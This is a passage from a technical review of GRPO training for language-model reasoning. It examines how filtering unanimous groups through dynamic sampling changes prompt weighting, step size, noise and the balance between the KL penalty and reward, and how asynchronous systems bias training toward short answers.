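The first step holds because $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla p$, and subtracting the constant $p$ has no effect on average. The second step is the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So large-group GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06 increases this average more than raising another from 0.50 to 0.51. The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 4.59 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 2 at 0.5.

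Groups of eight follow a flatter curve. Davis and Recht derive the exact curve from how much higher an answer's advantage is if it is right than if it is wrong, given that $s$ of the other $G-1$ answers are right. With seven others, the difference is 2.65 if all of them are wrong and 1.77 if three are right. Averaging this difference over $s$ gives the weight $w_G(p)$ again, and integrating the weight from 0 to $p$ gives the function $h$ for that group size. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, groups of eight achieve 93% of the large-group gradient at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.05, mainly because so many groups at 0.05 are unanimous.

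Leaving out the division makes expected reward the objective again. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), subtracting the full group mean then gives an expected gradient of $(G-1)/G$ times the true one, or seven-eighths for groups of eight. That factor is the same for every prompt, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. In the two-prompt example, the second prompt would contribute 0.19 times as much as the first under expected reward, compared with 0.253 under GRPO with groups of eight and 0.44 under GRPO in the large-group limit. Dynamic sampling leaves all three ratios unchanged.

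The division noticeably increases the share of the gradient that comes from very hard and very easy prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, giving each its own parameter and an initial pass rate drawn from the Big-Math records. With groups of eight, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 supplied 14.3% of the total gradient without the division and 17.0% with it. In the large-group limit, the corresponding figures for Big-Math are 13.9% and 24.7%. Davis and Recht say they see no reason to prefer any other function of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. This reweighting comes from the division, so it is present in GRPO without any filter.

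### What the larger step does

The size of the factor $1/Z$ depends on the model and the data. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, dynamic sampling with groups of eight generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many answers as plain GRPO over 300 updates, depending on the model. Since filling a batch takes $1/Z$ times as many draws, these ratios also estimate the average factor.

The factor can grow substantially during a run. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) recorded 88 steps of a production system that uses this filter. The share of groups it could keep fell from 53% to 27%, so $1/Z$ rose from 1.9 to 3.7. With plain gradient steps, this has the same effect as nearly doubling the learning rate relative to an unfiltered run.

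Whether that helps depends on how large the steps were already. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) gives the standard bound on the progress from one gradient step. For an objective whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and ignoring noise, a filtered step with learning rate $\eta$ improves the objective by at least

$$\frac{\eta}{Z}\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2Z}\Big)\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[g]\big\|^2.$$

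For a fixed average gradient, the guaranteed improvement is greatest when $\eta/Z=1/L$ and falls to zero at twice that value. If a learning rate was optimal under this bound when 53% of groups were mixed, the guaranteed improvement would be almost zero at 27%. However, the average gradient usually changes too. As more groups become unanimous, $\mathbb{E}[g]$ tends to shrink because it includes more zeros, and dividing by $Z$ offsets this. In effect, the step size decays on its own in an unfiltered run, and dynamic sampling removes that decay.

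Dynamic sampling also makes each update less noisy. This was part of the original argument for it in *DAPO*, which Gan and colleagues restate as saying that zero gradients shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Let $v$ be the mean squared length of a single group's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The variance of a batch of $B$ groups, relative to the squared length of its mean, is $(v-1)/B$ without the filter and $(Zv-1)/B$ with it. When single gradients are very noisy, $v$ is large and the filter multiplies the relative variance by about $Z$. In the two-prompt example, where $v$ is only 2.3, the relative variance falls by 60%.

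An unfiltered batch of $B/Z$ groups would reduce the noise by nearly as much as dynamic sampling does, since it contains about $B$ mixed groups. Dynamic sampling with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ is therefore almost the same algorithm as unfiltered GRPO with batch size $B/Z$ and learning rate $\eta/Z$. Both generate the same number of answers per update on average. Dropping unanimous groups without replacing them does little to reduce the relative noise, because it generates no extra answers.

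Many training systems use the optimiser Adam, which sets each parameter's step by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying all gradients by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so a constant factor of $1/Z$ cancels. If the factor grows during training, it does not cancel completely, because the average of squares usually covers a much longer period than the average of gradients and so lags behind it.

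The noise reduction matters under Adam too. If noise dominates, the filter multiplies the average gradient by $1/Z$ but the typical size of a batch gradient by only $1/\sqrt Z$. The useful part of Adam's step then grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt Z$, or 1.9 when 27% of groups are mixed. Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, the direction of its step can also change slightly if the filter reduces noise more in some parameters than in others, even though the direction of the average gradient stays the same. A larger unfiltered batch would have much the same effect, so this change does not show that the filter favours some prompts over others.

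### Conditions for the cancellation

The derivation relies on four conditions:

- The system replaces a discarded group by drawing a new prompt from $d_0$, independently of what it drew before.
- Whether it keeps a group depends only on whether the rewards in that group differ.
- It averages each group separately, so that a group's gradient does not depend on the rest of the batch.
- The loss has no other term, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

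Most recipes go through a shuffled dataset instead of drawing prompts independently. This changes little, because each prompt still gets one draw per pass. Resampling the same prompt until it yields a mixed group changes much more, because each prompt keeps its original share of the batch while its gradient still grows by a factor of $1/m(x)$, with nothing to offset the growth. In the two-prompt example, the second prompt's contribution would rise from 0.253 to 0.75 times the first's.

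Bay and Yearick's simulation uses this second rule under the name DAPO. It samples a group for each of the 6,000 prompts at every step and resamples any unanimous group. The rule raised the pass rates of the initially hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO did, but it required generating 3.5 times as many answers. That result does not apply to the procedure in *DAPO*, which moves on to new prompts. Cui and colleagues' extra retries for difficult software tasks also depart from the condition, because they make the number of draws depend on difficulty.

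Band filters and KL penalties also break these conditions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that, even without filtering, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the reward term by a factor that depends on the pass rate but leaves the KL term unchanged.

### Selecting groups by finishing time

A system's written algorithm can satisfy the condition on rewards while its implementation violates it, because the implementation has to select which mixed groups to use while others are still being generated. Taking the first groups to finish is quickest, but it favours prompts with short answers, since a group isn't finished until its longest answer is.

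Suppose two prompts both have a pass rate of 0.5 and equally strong gradients, but one needs much longer answers. If 90% of the first prompt's mixed groups finish before the batch is full and only 30% of the second's do, the first prompt contributes three times as much to the update. The gradients don't compensate for this, because a mixed group that finishes too late would have contributed a nonzero gradient, whereas a discarded unanimous group would have added nothing. Selecting for speed can also distort the gradient for a single prompt. If its right answers tend to be long, the groups that finish early will contain fewer of them, and the average gradient from those groups may not point toward a higher pass rate.

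Answers can differ greatly in length. At one step of the production run that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the median answer had 13,400 tokens, 10% had more than 69,400, and 1.3% reached the 100,000-token limit. *DORA* (2026), which describes another training system, calls the long answers indispensable because they carry rich learning signals.

In the remedy Zhang and colleagues describe, the system waits until every candidate group is complete, discards the unanimous ones, and fills the batch at random from the mixed groups. A group's speed no longer affects its chance of selection, but the update has to wait for the slowest answer.

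To recover some of that time, their system stops a group early if its first few answers agree and it looks unlikely to become mixed, then sets it aside to resume later. Discarding the stopped groups instead would distort the update. For example, consider a rule that discards every group of eight whose first four answers agree. If right and wrong answers take equally long, this rule would discard half of the groups with exactly one right answer but only 3% of the evenly split ones, which would take weight away from hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that their system recovers 98.9% of the groups that a full run would have kept, while cutting generation time by 37%.

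Asynchronous systems have more trouble with differences in finishing time, because they train on completed answers while others are still being written. At the start of a run, only the short answers have had time to finish, so training is biased towards them. This bias is temporary if the system eventually trains on everything it starts. In the long run, long answers then leave the queue as often as they enter it, so the mix of prompts in training matches the mix that the system sends out.

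DeepSeek (2026) describes this problem in its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which it trained asynchronously in nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. Short answers finish first and dominate the initial batches. To counter this, DeepSeek can limit how many answers from each dataset are in progress at once, which controls each dataset's share of the later batches, and it can discard short answers that come back early. The limits don't balance quick and slow problems within a dataset. Discarding early short answers counters the initial bias more directly, but it also selects by length, and the result depends on how closely that selection matches the eventual mix.

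Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) addresses the same start-up problem by delaying the first update until the system has generated several times as many answers as a batch needs, which gives long answers time to finish. For each batch, the system then sorts the available answers by length, divides them into bins and takes one from each bin, so every batch covers the full range of available lengths. This does not by itself preserve the cancellation, which applies across a whole group. If the system picks answers individually, the right and wrong answers to a prompt can end up in different updates.

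He, Jin and colleagues (2026) state the underlying condition in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, a mathematical analysis. They assume that the batches a system returns still give the correct gradient of expected reward on average, even though older versions of the model wrote the answers. They consider this reasonable for a large system that draws from a fixed stream of prompts and loses no results. They exclude systems that filter answers by completion time, for instance with timeouts or a maximum delay, because these filters can favour short answers.

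Their convergence bound also shows why an error in direction is more serious than a change in step size. The bound limits the average squared gradient over a run, which should approach zero as training converges. One of its terms is the mean squared length of the updates multiplied by the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate reduces it. Another is the squared bias of the updates, which is not multiplied by the learning rate. A team whose steps are too large because of $1/Z$ can lower the learning rate, but this will not restore the long answers that a finishing-time filter removed.

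DeepSeek and Upstage also limit how old their training data can be, which again puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer that takes a long time to write may begin under one version of the model and end several versions later. DeepSeek excludes tokens from the loss if they come from a version that is too old. Upstage does the same, and drops the whole answer if too small a fraction of its tokens is recent. These rules resemble the maximum-delay filters that He, Jin and colleagues leave out of their analysis, so a system that uses them cannot rely on the cancellation argument to show that the average direction of its updates is unchanged.

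## Second view: discarding changes the balance between reward and the other loss terms

The cancellation argument covers losses that contain only a reward term. Some recipes add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus (which encourages varied choices of the next token), and neither term depends on whether the answers are right. A unanimous group therefore has no reward gradient but still has a KL or entropy gradient, and discarding the group removes that gradient.

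*ExTra* (2026) proves this for the clipped GRPO loss with a KL penalty. *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a model that schedules power generation and data-centre work together.

Their system uses groups of two and gives every badly formatted schedule a reward of −0.5, so when both schedules are malformed, their advantages are zero and the only gradient comes from the KL penalty. That penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, which has already been trained on solved examples to produce well-formed schedules, and dropping the pair would remove this pull.

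This change in balance does not occur in recipes with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) observes that many recent recipes omit the KL penalty because clipping already limits each update. Most of the recipes tabulated earlier also omit it.

### The case for discarding

The Skywork-OR1 report (He et al.) argues for discarding unanimous groups because they add nothing to the reward term but do add to the KL and entropy terms. Keeping them raises the relative weight of those terms and may make training less stable. If half the groups in a batch are unanimous, averaging over the whole batch halves the reward gradient, while every group still contributes to the average KL gradient. If KL gradients are about equally strong in all groups, the KL penalty then has twice the relative weight it would have in a batch of only mixed groups, or five times if only 20%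 of groups are mixed.

The Skywork-OR1 report presents the instability as a possibility. It tests six other parts of the recipe separately, but not the discarding of groups. The final loss has no KL penalty, so within Skywork-OR1 the argument applies only to the entropy bonus. The system adjusts that bonus's coefficient to keep the model's entropy from falling below a target. If dropping groups weakened the bonus so much that entropy fell too low, the coefficient would rise to compensate, but the bonus would still come only from prompts with mixed groups.

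The stated objective, however, includes the penalty on every prompt, and a unanimous group still provides a valid sample of the penalty for its prompt. As a pass rate approaches 1, little reward remains to be gained, so under this objective the penalty should count for relatively more until the reward and penalty terms balance.

If the reward and the penalty balance at a pass rate of 0.95 on some prompt, then at that rate all the answers are right in 66% of groups of eight. In those groups the penalty slightly lowers the probability of the right answers, and in most of the others the reward raises it. The pass rate stays at 0.95 only if training includes both kinds of group. Discarding the unanimous groups keeps all of the upward push but removes part of the downward pull, so it departs from the objective. It could still make training more stable.

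### How far the balance moves

He and colleagues do not calculate the size of this effect. The calculation below does not come from the literature. It assumes an expressive policy and right-or-wrong rewards, and it subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

A filter keeps an answer only if its group is mixed. A right answer's group is mixed unless the other $G-1$ answers are all right as well, and the same reasoning applies to a wrong answer. The fractions of right and wrong answers that survive are therefore

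$$k_+=1-p^{G-1},\qquad k_-=1-(1-p)^{G-1}.$$

With groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.95, discarding leaves right answers with 30% of their KL weight and wrong answers with nearly all of theirs. At a pass rate of 0.05, these fractions are reversed.

The next ingredient is an estimate of the KL gradient from the sampled answers. A simple estimator multiplies each answer's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, by its score, $\nabla\log\pi$, and subtracts no baseline. Its average is the exact KL gradient, because

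$$\nabla\sum_y\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\sum_y\nabla\pi\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\sum_y\nabla\pi,$$

and the last sum is zero, since the probabilities always add up to one. Filtering multiplies each answer's term by $k_+$ or $k_-$. The reward gradient stays at $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$, because unanimous groups contributed nothing to it.

At a balance point, moving probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires

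$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,r(y)-\beta\,k(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

to have the same value for every answer $y$, where $k(y)$ is $k_+$ for right answers and $k_-$ for wrong ones. All right answers share the same $r$ and $k$, so they must share the same log-ratio, which is $\ln(p/p_0)$ if $p_0$ is the reference model's pass rate. For wrong answers it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$. Setting the two values of the expression equal gives

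$$\big(1-p^{G-1}\big)\ln\frac{p}{p_0}-\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}=\frac{G-1}{G\beta}.$$

The same equation holds for dropping and for dynamic sampling. Refilling the batch, or dividing by the number of kept groups, multiplies the reward and KL terms by the same factor, as long as both terms are computed from only the kept groups.

Without the filter, both factors in front of the logarithms are 1. At pass rates above $p_0$, both terms on the left are positive and the filter shrinks them, so the pass rate must be higher for them to reach the same total. Filtering therefore always moves the balance towards reward.

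With $G=8$, $p_0=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, filtering raises the balance point from about 0.706 to 0.713. Unfiltered training falls short of the stated objective's optimum, 0.731, because subtracting the group mean leaves only seven-eighths of the reward gradient. The filter happens to make up about a quarter of that shortfall.

The shift is small because the answers that filtering removes contribute little to the penalty's pull on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.95 with $p_0=0.5$, the left side of the equation is 2.94 without the filter and 2.50 with it, so discarding two-thirds of the groups removes only 15% of the pull. Wrong answers are much rarer at this pass rate than in the reference model, so each has a large log-ratio, and nearly all of them are in mixed groups, which the filter keeps.

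Small groups make the effect larger. With groups of two, as in *PowerAtlas*, right answers keep a fraction $1-p$ of their KL weight and wrong answers keep a fraction $p$. The balance point for $p_0=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ then moves from 0.62 to 0.71.

A small $\beta$ also makes the relative change larger. As the pass rate approaches 1, $1-p^{G-1}$ approaches zero and the first term of the equation vanishes. The remaining failure rate is then

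$$1-p\approx(1-p_0)\,e^{-(G-1)/(G\beta)}$$

with the filter, and $1/p_0$ times as much without it. In other words, filtering multiplies the remaining failure rate by $p_0$. For $p_0=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, it falls from 0.016% to 0.008%. If the reference model solved only one attempt in twenty, filtering would leave a twentieth of the failures, although both numbers would be tiny.

When $p_0$ is very small, the filtered equation can have several solutions. For $p_0=0.001$, $\beta=0.15$ and groups of eight, the unfiltered balance point is 0.25, while the filtered equation has solutions at 0.26, 0.90 and 0.997. A model that starts from the reference stops at 0.26. A model that has already passed 0.90, for example through an earlier stage of training without a penalty, continues to 0.997, because discarding its unanimous groups also removes their penalty.

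### Other ways of computing the penalty

These factors depend on the estimator. GRPO's original penalty gives each answer's score the weight $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ instead of the log-ratio. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over answers from the reference model instead of the current one. Repeating the steps above with this weight gives

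$$(p-p_0)\left(\frac{1-p^{G-1}}{p}+\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{1-p}\right)=\frac{G-1}{G\beta}.$$

The next table gives the balance points for both estimators, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division replaces the factor $\frac{G-1}{G}$ with the effective prompt weight $w_G(p)$. All entries use groups of eight, $p_0=0.5$ and $\beta=1$.

| Reward term | KL estimator | All groups | Mixed groups only |
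|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | Log-ratio | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| Mean subtracted | GRPO's original | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Also divided by standard deviation | Log-ratio | 0.914 | 0.948 |
| Also divided by standard deviation | GRPO's original | 0.818 | 0.825 |

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the balance much more than filtering does. According to Vojnovic and Yun, in large groups it has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by the reward's standard deviation. At a pass rate of 0.95 the standard deviation is 0.22, so the penalty has less than a quarter of its nominal strength even without filtering. The division also brings the model to higher pass rates, where more groups are unanimous, so filtering makes more difference in the third row, cutting the failure rate from 8.6% to 5.2%.

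The limit for small $\beta$ also depends on the estimator, and the factor $p_0$ appears only with the log-ratio estimator. With GRPO's original penalty, mean-subtracted rewards and $\beta=0.1$, filtering lowers the failure rate only from 5.4% to 5.2%, and the relative difference between the two rates approaches zero as $\beta$ shrinks.

A recipe can also subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before computing advantages. *ARES* (2025) compares this with a separate KL loss and recommends the latter. The paper argues that merging the penalty into the reward adds task-irrelevant noise to the comparison within a group, which raises the variance of the advantages and the gradient.

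Merging does help in one way when a recipe filters groups. The formula for the optimal policy implies that $r-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the recipe subtracts the full log-ratio from the reward, all the advantages at $\pi^*$ are zero in both mixed and unanimous groups, so $\pi^*$ remains a balance point whichever groups the filter removes. The extra variance also disappears at $\pi^*$, because the penalty exactly offsets the difference in reward. The objection in *ARES* can still apply far from the optimum.

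At the penalty coefficients that recipes use, filtering barely moves the balance point of an expressive policy. Cui and colleagues train with groups of 16 and a coefficient of 0.001. With GRPO's original estimator, mean-subtracted rewards and $p_0=0.5$, the failure rate at balance would be about 0.05% with or without the filter. With the log-ratio estimator, it would be too small to measure in either case. A real network may never reach this balance, and updates for different prompts can conflict. In practice, the penalty's influence during training matters more than where an ideal model would stop.

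### What happens when the filter covers the KL and entropy terms

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on these terms directly, as they looked for a stable recipe before studying how to allocate computing power. They trained on two sets of mathematics problems, sorted by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved each problem in 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems with solve rates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the hard set had 5,000 that the model solved at most once.

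On the easy set, the usual KL and entropy terms gave the highest reward. The main risk there was that the model's entropy would collapse early and stall learning. On the hard set, the same terms destabilised training. Filtering out the KL and entropy gradients from unanimous groups reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Removing both terms entirely made training more stable and raised the reward. Cheng and colleagues therefore used no filter in their final recipe, but kept both terms for easy problems and removed both for hard and mixed sets.

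The fractions $k_+$ and $k_-$ help to explain this pattern, since they apply to any loss term that sums contributions from individual answers. With groups of eight, the smallest size in the main study, wrong answers to a problem with a pass rate of one in sixteen keep only 36% of their KL and entropy weight after filtering. At pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6, both right and wrong answers keep more than 90%, so the filter makes little difference early in training. It would remove more as the model improved and more groups contained only right answers, which is also when a model risks losing its entropy.

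The hard-set result supports He and colleagues' concern, because removing unanimous groups from the extra terms made training steadier. But it doesn't show that their remedy is better than leaving the terms out altogether. Cheng and colleagues report that an entropy bonus alone could make entropy and answer length grow out of control on hard problems, whereas a KL penalty could delay or prevent early instability. Both terms contribute gradients on an all-wrong group, so discarding the whole group also removes the penalty's stabilising effect there. A test that filtered only the entropy bonus and kept the penalty on every group would separate these effects.

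*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the opposite extreme by training on 190 MATH problems, each with 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that were either all right or all wrong. Training used GRPO with, by default, groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The advantages vanished on these problems and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model close to the reference model instead of improving it, and excludes them from its other experiments.

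The KL penalty can dominate the updates even if it is weak. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the KL gradient is zero, both for the log-ratio estimator and for GRPO's original one. Something else has to move the model before the penalty can pull it back. A few mixed groups could have done this. A problem with no success in 512 attempts may still have a pass rate of 0.58%, the 95% upper confidence limit, and at that rate 4.6% of groups of eight would be mixed.

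The run therefore confirms the algebra, but it can't show how much the penalty from unanimous groups matters in an ordinary batch. In such a batch, mixed groups keep moving the model away from the reference, and the penalty acts on unanimous groups after the model has moved. Many unanimous groups also come from prompts the model sometimes solves, as the Big-Math estimates showed.

### Denominators and scaling factors

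Even if unanimous groups contributed no gradient at all, they could still affect an update by changing its denominator. The balance between reward and penalty is unchanged only if both terms have the same denominator.

Suppose a recipe averages the reward term over mixed groups but the KL term over all groups. Every prompt keeps its penalty, but the reward gradient grows by a factor of $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the share of mixed groups. Relative to the reward term, the penalty then has a coefficient of $\beta Z$ instead of $\beta$. In the production run that Zhang and colleagues recorded, $Z$ fell from 53% to 27%. With this recipe, a coefficient fixed at 0.01 would have acted like 0.0053 at first and 0.0027 later.

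Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as ScaleRL does, introduces a similar dependence. The zeros from unanimous groups lower that standard deviation. If all groups are the same size and a share $Z$ of them is mixed, every non-zero advantage becomes $1/\sqrt Z$ times as large as it would be with the zeros left out.

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their method trains small models that handle images and text, and puts a larger model's answers into the prompts for difficult questions. It also stores difficult questions and samples them again later, which produces many unanimous groups. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, they compared no scaling across the batch, scaling with unanimous groups left out of the standard deviation, and scaling with them included. They tested each option on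 10 text, 16 image and 5 video benchmarks.

Leaving the zeros out gave the best results in all three families, and including them was clearly worse than not scaling at all. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to noise. In a mini-batch of 32 groups, including the zeros enlarges the advantages by a factor of 1.4 when 16 groups are mixed and by a factor of four when only two are, so the updates based on the fewest useful answers are amplified the most.

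This breaks a condition of the cancellation argument, since the weight of a group now depends on which other groups are in its mini-batch. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this uneven weighting from that of the larger average step. A lower learning rate could correct the step size but not the uneven weighting. Lee and colleagues use no KL penalty. In a recipe that has one as a separate loss, including the zeros would also strengthen the reward relative to the penalty, because the scaling applies only to advantages.

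Averaging over tokens makes the calculation depend on answer length too. Because He and colleagues divide both the reward term and the entropy bonus by the number of kept tokens, the division does not change the balance between them within a batch.

Counting the discarded tokens in the denominator would make the update depend on answers that contribute no reward gradient. Suppose two batches contain the same mixed groups, whose answers average 6,000 tokens, and each batch has as many unanimous groups as mixed ones. The unanimous groups are solved problems with 2,000-token answers in the first batch and failed problems with 16,000-token answers in the second. The average over all answers is then 4,000 tokens in the first batch and 11,000 in the second, so the same mixed groups would have 2.75 times as much influence in the first. Dividing by only the kept tokens removes this difference.

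Using both denominators in the same loss would change the balance again. If unanimous groups contain two-thirds of a batch's tokens, and a recipe divides the reward term by kept tokens but the KL term by all tokens, the KL penalty's effective coefficient is a third of the stated one. Long failed answers would then weaken the penalty on every prompt in the batch, including those with mixed groups.

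## Third view: filtering withholds training from the hardest and easiest prompts

Eight wrong answers out of eight are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Some critics of filtering therefore argue that many discarded groups come from prompts the model could solve with more attempts. On this view, a recipe that discards these groups trains mostly on prompts of medium difficulty and never teaches the model the hard ones.

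### The case against discarding

*Reinforce-Ada* makes this case most fully. It calls unanimous groups a statistical artefact of too few samples, and supports this with measurements on problems from Open-R1, a mathematics dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of the problems in a single attempt (pass@1), but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). The share of problems with only right answers fell from 35.3% with four answers per problem to 10.2% with 256. The last two figures must describe the other model in the comparison, a checkpoint from later in training, because a model with a pass@1 of 26.5% cannot get all four answers right on 35.3% of problems.

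The model can therefore solve most of the problems that it fails in a small group, though it solves some of them only rarely. If its pass rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts and a 4% chance in eight.

The paper also understates the chance of an all-wrong group in its example. For a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, that chance is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The paper gives about 19%, which is the figure for groups of 16.

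*Reinforce-Ada* concludes from this that dynamic sampling fails at both ends of the difficulty range. Every prompt gets the same number of answers, so hard prompts mostly produce groups that are all wrong, nearly solved prompts mostly produce groups that are all correct, and the filter discards both. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for hard prompts. In their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 20% of groups were still all wrong late in training. They argue that filtering out such prompts may remove a crucial source of learning, because learning often comes from turning failures into successes.

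### Why keeping the groups would not help

The discarded groups would have given no reward gradient without the filter either. The signal is missing because the groups are small. Dropping and dynamic sampling also leave the prompt in the dataset. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 yields a mixed group of eight on 34% of visits, with or without filtering. Even if the model never improved on that prompt, ten passes through the data would give a 98% chance of at least one mixed group.

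*Reinforce-Ada* contains a measurement that bears on this directly. It took 5,000 prompts from its harder training set, sorted them by the base model's pass rate in 16 attempts, and compared accuracy after training:

| Base model's pass rate | Prompts | Base model | GRPO | DAPO | Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 0.2 | 3,082 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
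| 0.2 to 0.5 | 870 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 63 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

DAPO trails GRPO only on the 63 easy prompts. If discarding all-wrong groups kept a model from learning hard prompts, DAPO would trail in the first two rows as well. The paper suggests that DAPO did worse on easy prompts because it discards those with high pass rates, but GRPO gets no reward gradient from all-right groups either. The gap of 13 percentage points is only about eight prompts and may be chance. Alternatively, the larger steps that come with dynamic sampling may have made the model forget more.

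### Where the objection holds

Dynamic sampling generates extra answers to fill a batch, and a recipe could instead use those answers on the prompts that have just failed. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) estimates that a full batch takes several times as much computation as a plain GRPO step. In the earlier example with two prompts, whose pass rates are 0.5 and 0.05, a full batch takes 50% more answers.

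Suppose the hard prompt has produced eight wrong answers. Eight more attempts at it will include a right answer 34% of the time, while eight answers to a freshly drawn prompt will form a mixed group 66% of the time, so moving on yields more mixed groups for the same computation. Retrying the hard prompt is better only if progress on it matters more than progress on other prompts, and nothing in the stated objective implies that it does.

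Permanently removing a prompt, by contrast, does take away later chances to learn from it. A rule that excluded every prompt after 16 failures would have removed all 984 prompts in the first row of the table, yet plain GRPO brought the model to 34% on them.

The loss from excluding nearly solved prompts is harder to detect. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each of 7,500 MATH problems. It never failed on 2,455 of them, and it failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. A rule that excludes a prompt after 16 right answers out of 16 would soon remove most of this second set. A prompt with four failures in 128, for instance, has about a 60% chance of exclusion per visit. But ordinary training on those 2,147 problems raised average accuracy on five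 benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%, so an ordinary run would have lost very little by excluding them.

Kim and colleagues gained much more accuracy from the same problems with a different method. They took one wrong answer to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Accuracy rose to 44.5%. Each training prompt is a problem followed by the beginning of a wrong answer, so the method replaces the prompt distribution $d_0$ with another one.

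### Drawing again from the same prompt

A recipe can also stay with a prompt until it has both a right and a wrong answer. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe dynamic sampling in DAPO this way and calculate what it would cost. If the first answer is right, which happens with probability $p$, the wait for a wrong one takes $1/(1-p)$ further answers on average. If the first is wrong, the wait for a right one takes $1/p$. The expected number of answers is

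$$p\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)+(1-p)\Big(1+\frac1p\Big)=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1.$$

That is 3 answers at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01. The formula is right, but DAPO draws another prompt instead of continuing to sample the same one, so it never generates more than $G$ answers per visit to a hard prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues derive the same formula and use it only to calculate how many answers a prompt needs before it gives any gradient.

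The two rules also optimise different things. Redrawing whole groups of eight from the same prompt until one is mixed raises the hard prompt's relative contribution from 0.253 to about 0.75. This is the ratio of the two prompts' average gradients from mixed groups in Bay and Yearick's simplified model, $0.349/0.468$. Getting a mixed group takes about 24 answers for the hard prompt and 8 for the other.

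In general, redrawing changes the effective prompt weight from $w_G(p)$ to $w_G(p)/m(p)$, where $m(p)$ is the chance that a group is mixed. For very hard prompts $w_G$ is close to $\sqrt{G-1}$ and $m$ is close to $Gp$, so the weight is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G\,p},$$

or $0.33/p$ for groups of eight. A weight proportional to $1/p$ is what a recipe would use to maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate. Near a pass rate of 1 the weight grows in the same way, as $0.33/(1-p)$.

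### Giving hard prompts more answers

*Reinforce-Ada* adopts the logarithm on purpose. It attributes the problem to the stated objective, which values a given gain in pass rate the same on every prompt. The paper proposes maximising the average of a function that rises most steeply at low pass rates, such as $\log p$. With $\log p$, a prompt's weight is $1/p$, so the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has weight 20 and the one with 0.5 has weight 2. In the two-prompt example, the hard prompt then contributes 1.9 times as much as the other, compared with 0.19 times under expected reward.

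Sampling more answers from hard prompts can produce this weighting, but only if the loss is combined in certain ways. If the loss is a sum over answers, a prompt with three times as many answers counts three times as much. If the loss is first averaged within each prompt, and the baseline introduces no bias, the extra answers reduce noise without changing the objective.

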